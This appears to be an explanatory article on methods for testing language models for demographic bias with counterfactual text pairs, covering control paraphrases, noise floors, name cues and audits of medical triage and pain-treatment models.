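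All nine exceptions came from two of the tasks. In one of these, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the original answer no longer held for 5 of 25 rewrites. This makes the flip rate for that task hard to interpret. RoBERTa changed its answer for 7.6% of the rewrites, but if a fifth of them need a different answer, a model that got every question right would change its answer for 20%. A sample of 25 can't establish the true share, but it is enough to show that the 7.6% may not reflect any bias.

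The trained program produced better grammar than older tools. One rule-based program turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek", while the trained program correctly wrote "his". It still made simple errors, such as changing "A 'black Austin Powers?'" into "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'" without changing "A" to "An".

### Letting a model write both texts

A language model can also write both texts of a pair from scratch. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues built a tool called CAFFE that does this, described in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). It starts from the 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, the benchmark in which Blodgett and colleagues found very few faultless tests. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced each pair to a topic and two groups, for example "emotional sensitivity", "gay men" and "straight men". Two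 of the researchers checked and corrected all 1,508 triples.

GPT-4o mini then generated pairs of prompts from each triple in four styles, such as a question or a request for a recommendation. It generated twelve pairs per triple in each style, for a total of 72,384, and the researchers reviewed only some of them.

This approach makes it easy to match the wording of two prompts, but deciding whether they should get the same answer is harder. One pair consists of questions about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men. Only the group differs, but because the questions are about the group, a good answer about gay men might mention coming out or homophobia. The pair is therefore an asymmetric counterfactual, even though the two prompts have the same structure.

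CAFFE reports a fairness bug when the similarity between the two answers falls below a threshold. Parziale and colleagues tried three similarity measures with a threshold of 0.9. On GPT-4o mini's answers, a measure based on which words occur together reported bugs in 75.05% of pairs, while one based on BERT reported them in at most 6.32%. They chose the first because it found the most bugs. But nobody judged which of the differing answers were unfair, so a higher count could equally mean more false alarms. Answers about different groups naturally use different words, and a measure based on words will detect some of those differences.

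In *SCOPE* (April 2026), Parziale, Voria and colleagues published a larger dataset made in the same way, with 120,640 pairs on 1,438 topics. They describe every pair as validated, but the manual checks they report cover only the triples. Each triple produced 80 pairs, so one unsuitable topic can lead to 80 unsuitable tests. One pair asks how "ease of employment" affects men and how it affects women. Accurate answers could differ here too, since men and women experience the job market differently.

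The demonstration used ten pairs. In the pairs about race that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, the two answers shared only a modest part of their vocabulary. This is weak evidence of bias, because two answers to an identical prompt may also use different words.

### Checking rewrites automatically

Checking every finished pair would help with these problems, but people can't read hundreds of thousands of them, so some testers use another language model to do it. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, February 2026) did this in an audit of 18 models that grade call-centre workers. The models read a transcript and answer questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer. On 3,000 real transcripts, the models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

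Some edits changed only names or pronouns, while others added phrases to the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each edited transcript kept the meaning of the original. If not, the program discarded the edit and tried again, up to three times.

Retrying gives the tester more pairs, but it doesn't make the accepted ones more accurate. Suppose 80% of the attempts to edit a difficult transcript change its meaning, and the checker catches half of these and accepts every good edit. Of all attempts, 20% are good, 40% are bad but pass, and the checker rejects the other 40%. Two thirds of the accepted edits are therefore bad, however often the program retries. Allowing up to three retries would raise the share of such transcripts that end up in the test from 60% to 97%, so the test would contain more bad pairs.

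The size of the edit may also matter in this audit. Averaged over the models, changing the worker's name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.0% of judgements. Changing the name and adding cues, such as a few words of Spanish, flipped 9.7%. The cues signal ethnicity more strongly, but they also change more of the text. Making the worker's language more or less formal flipped 7.1%, slightly more than the 6.8% for changing gender. A model's judgement can therefore flip even when the meaning is preserved, so a flip after a successful meaning check may have nothing to do with identity.

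### Can a model be trusted as the checker?

The best recent evidence on models as checkers comes from tests of grammar. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studies pairs of sentences, one labeled acceptable and the other unacceptable, which researchers use to test whether a language model prefers the acceptable one. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the labels, and a good checker should find those pairs.

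Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judges each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judges each. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, no more than half the judges chose the intended sentence. They tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could find these pairs, and compared the models with small panels drawn from the same judges, using the remaining judges as the standard.

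| Checker | Agreement with the majority, English | Rejected pairs found, English | Rejected pairs found, French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 50% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 49% |
| Models choosing the better sentence | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% | 38% to 46% |
| Models rating each sentence separately | 81.2% to 90.1% | 38% to 52% | 68% to 75% |
| Models asked whether speakers would accept the label | 84.1% to 91.7% | 28% to 40% | 47% to 67% |

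Agreement can be misleading, as the third row shows, because only 19 of the 348 English labels lacked support. A checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time but find none of the bad pairs. The models approved nearly every pair when they chose the better sentence. When they rated sentences separately, they found more of the rejected pairs but also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported. No model matched a panel of three people on F1 in either language. The gap between people and models was smaller in French, and the English shares are uncertain because they are based on 19 pairs.

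Tang and Qu also gave the pairs to ten smaller language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the smaller models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the checker had wrongly flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting every pair the checker flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In a repetition in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, the corresponding figures were 13.4 and 1.6 points.

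Part of this gap is ordinary difficulty, since pairs that a single human judge flagged were also 13.7 points harder for the smaller models in the English and French data. But the main checker's gap was 5.8 points larger. Tang and Qu suggest that the checker and the tested models were trained on similar text and therefore have trouble with the same sentences, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

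### What carries over to fairness pairs

The warning about agreement applies to any checker. If most rewrites are good, a checker that approves nearly all of them will look accurate, so testers should have people judge a sample and report what share of the *bad* rewrites the checker catches. Fryer and colleagues have some data of this kind for a much simpler checker. It had passed each of LaMDA's rewrites as free of references to the group, but human raters found such references in 29% of the rewrites about Islam and 56% of those about transgender people.

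The pattern in the mistakes could be more serious for fairness tests. Suppose a model associates Muslims with terrorism. When used as a checker, it may classify a swap from "Muslim" to "Christian" in a comment about airport security as a change in meaning, and reject the pair. A tested model with the same association would probably flip on that pair, so rejecting it would make the tested model look fairer than it is. The risk is greatest when the checker and the tested model are the same or closely related. This is an inference from the results on grammar, and neither the call-centre audit nor Tang and Qu measured it.

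The percentages don't carry over, because judging whether one sentence is acceptable is a different task from judging whether a long transcript has kept its meaning. Native speakers also set the standard for acceptability, whereas people may disagree on moral grounds about whether two groups' texts deserve the same answer. Tang and Qu cite a 2024 study in which Felkner and colleagues found that language models can't replace human annotators for fairness benchmarks.

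A model can still reduce the work by sorting the pairs and leaving the decisions to people. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. A random sample of the accepted pairs also needs checking, because most of the bad English pairs in their study were ones the models had accepted when choosing the better sentence. Both checks need more than one reader per pair, since a single person found only about half of the pairs that the majority rejected.

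## Control edits: how much of the difference comes from any change of wording

Even a pair of texts that matches in grammar and meaning can falsely suggest bias, because language models also change their answers after harmless edits. If a gender swap flips 15% of a model's answers to medical questions, but rewording a sentence flips 14%, the model may not have a serious gender bias. A tester can check by making control edits, such as paraphrases, to the same texts and comparing the two flip rates.

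Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with control edits on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender is clinically irrelevant. For each question, they made one version with all the gendered words swapped and a control version in which GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence. The rewording changed about the same share of tokens as the swap. They tested two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

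| Model size | Flips after the gender swap | Flips after the paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the swap had no more effect than the paraphrase. For the smaller model, the excess could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% is not good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

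The p-value of 0.27 doesn't show that gender has no extra effect either. It implies a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, so the true excess could be anywhere from about −1.7 to 3.2 points. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points is well inside that range, so both models may have the same small sensitivity to gender.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a tester runs a gender swap and a matched paraphrase on the same 1,000 items. The swap flips 8% of the answers and the paraphrase flips 6%.

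| | Paraphrase flips the answer | Paraphrase doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap flips the answer | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Swap doesn't | 25 | 895 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The 35 items that flip under both edits cancel out, so the difference depends only on the 45 and the 25:

*difference = (45 − 25) / 1,000 = 2.0 percentage points*

*standard error = √(45 + 25 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.83 percentage points*

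The 95% confidence interval is 2.0 ± 1.6, or 0.4 to 3.6 points. Treating the two flip rates as if they came from separate sets of items would give a standard error of 1.14 points and an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, which includes zero. Using the same items for both edits therefore makes the test more sensitive.

The tester can conclude that the swap changes more answers than the paraphrase does, but not that wording caused 60 of the swap's 80 flips and gender caused the other 20. The same item can flip after the paraphrase because of the wording and after the swap because of gender.

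The comparison also doesn't show whether the model treats women worse, so the tester has to count how many of the swap's 80 flips went against the woman and how many went against the man. If 44 went against the woman and 36 against the man, the net gap is 0.8 points, with an interval from about −1 to 2.6, which is no real evidence of a preference. If the counts were 60 and 20, the net gap would be 4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.7. That would be strong evidence of a preference even if the paraphrase had also flipped 80 answers, because random instability should hurt men and women about equally.

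### Shifts too small to flip an answer

To catch shifts that a flip rate misses, Yang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit and M is their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where the sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02.

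A paired t-test checks whether the average divergence is higher under the swap than under the paraphrase of the same text. For flip rates, the texts are resampled with replacement 1,000 times to count how often the swap's rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

They applied these tests to MedPerturb, a dataset from a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The four kinds of edit were swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases like "I think", and adding colourful language. Comparing each edit with matched paraphrases on five measures gave 120 tests across the questions and models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only five were significant, all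 for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The number 120 overstates the evidence, because the five measures describe the same answers. With 100 texts and a strict correction, the tests could also miss a modest effect. On one of the three questions, the smaller model answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 unedited descriptions, so few answers were likely to flip. The method can detect very large effects, however. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, the gender swap flipped 87% and 96% of the answers.

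It can also detect a small effect that has a consistent direction. In one test, Qwen3-32B read 4,472 short biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the person from a man to a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.61, enough to turn an even chance into 38%. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that this shift rarely changed its answer, so a tester who counted only changed answers would have seen almost no bias.

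Direction also matters for their result on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. On the larger Llama model, changing the person from White to Black multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 2.7 on average. Yet none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age they tested differed significantly from a paraphrase. These tests compared only the *size* of the shifts. If paraphrases move half the scores up and half down, while the change of race moves them all up by the same amount, the sizes are equal and the test finds no difference. The result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent preference for Black applicants.

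### The pain-treatment study, repeated

Q-Pain is a set of patient cases for testing whether models treat pain differently by race and gender. The original 2021 study found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, was more likely to refuse pain treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with 50 cases and eight identities, comparing 28 pairs of identities. They found five significant differences, compared with seven in the original. In three of the five, the model was more likely to refuse Asian men. The largest gap was 2.9 percentage points, between Asian and Hispanic men.

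They then paraphrased one text from each pair, changing about as many tokens as differed between the two texts. In four of the five significant comparisons, the paraphrase also had a significant effect. They conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording.

Four out of five is not far above chance, because paraphrasing had a significant effect in 18 of the 28 comparisons, and five picked at random would include about three of those. The one exception had the largest racial gap. Two significant effects can also differ greatly in size, so the tester has to test the difference between them.

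Yang and colleagues ran such a test for Black and White men and for Asian and White men. In both comparisons, GPT-2 Large did not refuse the non-White patients significantly more than the paraphrase would explain. But neither pair was among the five that had shown a significant gap, so the repeat weakens the original finding without refuting it. Two newer Qwen3 models showed no significant bias against Black or Asian men in the same test.

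### Is a paraphrase a fair control?

A paraphrase that changes many more words than the swap is an unfair control. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate on the question about managing at home rose from 6% to 14%. A heavy paraphrase can therefore hide the effect of a one-word swap, and a light paraphrase can make the model look biased when the swap changes many words.

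GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write each paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target edit size. For the two gender edits, 196 of the 200 paraphrases came that close. The colourful rewrites were much harder to match. One took 222 token changes in a text of 58 tokens, and the closest acceptable paraphrase for it took 142.

Two edits of the same size may not be equally harmless. In one example, the gender swap and the paraphrase each change a single token, with the paraphrase turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache". But the model has to assess the ache, and "fairly" may sound a little stronger than "somewhat". If the paraphrase flips the answer for that reason, the gender swap needs a larger effect than it should to stand out from the control. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a null result means only that the swap is indistinguishable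 from the control.

Another control keeps the original wording and adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The gender edits didn't have a larger effect than this control either, though adding nine words is a bigger edit than most gender swaps.

A better control would resemble the swap as closely as possible without changing the protected attribute. For a test that changes "Emily" to "Lakisha", the obvious control is "Emily" to "Allison", another name common among White women. This also changes one name in the same position and keeps the medical details the same. It's harder to find an equivalent for "man" and "woman", so a tester may need several imperfect controls. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, plan three: an identical text, a text with a sham attribute and a text with a rare token.

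### When the answer changes but the text doesn't

Running an identical prompt repeatedly measures the noise floor, the rate at which a model changes its answer when the wording stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases, unchanged, ten times each through a model that triages the patient, orders tests and prescribes drugs in several steps. Two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

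They also work out how this noise floor relates to the flip rate. Suppose the model takes an action with probability p for one version of a patient and q for the other. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are independent, the expected flip rate between the versions is

*flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²*

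For example, suppose the model prescribes an opioid to the man 60% of the time and to the woman 50% of the time. The noise floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point disparity raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend counting the direction of the flips, as in the worked comparison, although opposite effects in different cases can still cancel out.

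Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, removes most of the noise but not always all of it. Three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware then gave the same answers on repeated runs, but a model hosted by a provider didn't. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise (confidence interval 18% to 64%).

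Vladimirova and colleagues recommend giving both texts the same random seed. Suppose the model outputs "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of "yes", which is 0.60 for one text and 0.62 for the other. If both texts use the same random number, the answers differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.62, or 2% of the time. With separate random numbers, the answers would differ about 48% of the time.

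In their pain audit, Young and Matthews found that the seed didn't help in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including every configuration with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. This is probably because once two long chains of reasoning diverge, the same random numbers apply to different sentences.

Shared seeds can also make a comparison with the noise floor misleading. In the same audit, the small model Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 8.3% of reruns with a new seed. When the patient's name changed but the seed didn't, the rate was 7.6%, so the name's effect seems smaller than the noise. When both changed, as a fair comparison requires, the rate was 11.8%. Across most of the larger study, the excess over the noise floor was tiny, with a median of half a percentage point.

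Removing the randomness between reruns doesn't replace a control edit. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model in the MedPerturb data, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. But in 12 of those 14, including two gender swaps on the larger model, the change was no greater than a paraphrase would produce. The two tests use different statistics, so the exact count may depend partly on the methods.

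### Names as cues

Swapping one first name for another leaves the grammar intact, but the two names can differ in how common they are and in how many tokens the model splits them into. Both differences tend to follow race and gender. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, controlled for these factors while swapping first names in tests of social common sense. They found that the models' answers were affected both by the race, ethnicity and gender associated with a name and by its number of tokens. Researchers who ignore token counts could therefore mistake the effect of a rare spelling for racial bias.

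Names also suggest social class. To test gender alone, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses first names with no strong class association, such as Carla and Rodrigo. To study gender and class together, it uses names typical of richer and poorer people for each gender. A tester can then see whether a gender gap is the same in both classes.

The choice of name within a group can also affect the ratings. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White male names. Patients from the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, Young and Matthews might have reported a general bias against White men. They didn't formally test the difference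 between the names, so they offer the name effect only as a hypothesis.

Using many names averages out such quirks, but it doesn't remove what a group's names have in common, such as class. It also doesn't help if the model fails to connect the names with the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They used 50 names per combination of race and gender from each of three published lists, and the lists gave nearly identical results.

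When asked to label the user's race as "Black", "White" or "Unknown", GPT-5.2 correctly labeled 99% of Black users who stated their race, but only 9% to 36% when it had to infer race from a name, depending on the list of names. A cautious model may answer "Unknown" even if the name affects its advice. Still, if an audit based on names finds no racial gap, the model may be fair, or it may not have linked the names to race.

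The choice of cue can reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to get better outcomes with at least one cue and worse outcomes with another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Results for dialect and earlier conversations differed most often from those for the majority of cues. These two cues also change much more of the text than a name does, so the reversals probably include effects of wording unrelated to race.

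### Gender and name in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, changed gender and name together, then separately. They built short patient descriptions from real emergency-department records, added invented first names, and asked five models, at temperature zero, to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The combined edit changed the patient's gender and pronouns and replaced the name with one typical of the other gender and the same race.

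Of 9,368 descriptions, 22 got no gender-swapped version because it would have been clinically implausible, as with pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. This rule removes only the most obvious asymmetric counterfactuals, where gender can change the right answer. For example, abdominal pain in a young woman may indicate an ectopic pregnancy, so a different urgency level for a man with the same symptoms isn't necessarily wrong. Young and Matthews therefore describe their results as disagreements between paired answers, not as measured harm to patients.

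The ratio in the table is the number of flips that made the woman less urgent divided by the number that made the man less urgent. For the last column, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both texts and changed the remaining pronouns to "they".

| Model | Flips, gender and name swapped | Ratio | Flips, name, age and gender removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
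| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Before the experiment, Young and Matthews decided to treat flip rates below 5% as noise. All five models exceeded 5%, so Young and Matthews concluded all five were sensitive to gender. As a check, they ran 500 descriptions through Gemini twice, and the answers differed in only two of the 499 valid pairs. They didn't repeat this check on the other four models.

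The last column suggests that 5% was far too low for some of the models. The two texts of a pair differed only in gender, name and pronouns, so removing these should make them identical, and any remaining flips should be noise. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often on these texts as after the gender swap, or more often, so their flip rates aren't evidence of sensitivity to gender. Removing the patient's age may have made some cases harder to judge and so increased the noise. Running the unedited texts twice would show how much noise the removal added.

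The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 770 flips and the man less urgent in about 360, a ratio of 2.15 and a net gap of 4.4% of all pairs. Noise alone wouldn't favour one gender so strongly, and the ratio fell to 1.00 when the texts no longer mentioned gender. The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 flips and the man less urgent in 10. A tester who compared only flip rates would have missed this bias, because 12.0% is almost the same as 11.9%.

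Young and Matthews then changed one thing at a time for two of the models. When they changed only the name, they used another name of the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha", so this change is a control edit.

| What changed | DeepSeek flips | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flips | Gemini ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
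| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, the control edit flipped nearly as many answers as the full swap, but in no particular direction. Changing only the gender produced a net gap of about 2.4% of pairs, roughly half that of the full swap. The name may account for the rest by making the patient's gender clearer. But changing only the gender produces mismatched texts like "Keisha, 59-year-old male", so the comparison doesn't isolate the name's contribution.

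Changing only the name or only the gender flipped more of Gemini's answers than changing both. A difference between cloud services seems a more likely explanation than Young and Matthews' suggestion that a matching name and gender stabilise the model's judgement, and that its bias against women comes from the combination. The single-change runs used a different service from the main experiment, and their 28,038 answers are exactly enough for three edited versions of 9,346 texts, with none left for the unedited texts. Each comparison was therefore apparently between an edited text on one service and the original on the other. The third edit, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, gave a similar flip rate of 18.0%, as would be expected if the change of service caused most of the flips. Running the unedited texts through the second service would show how many flips occur without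 any edit.
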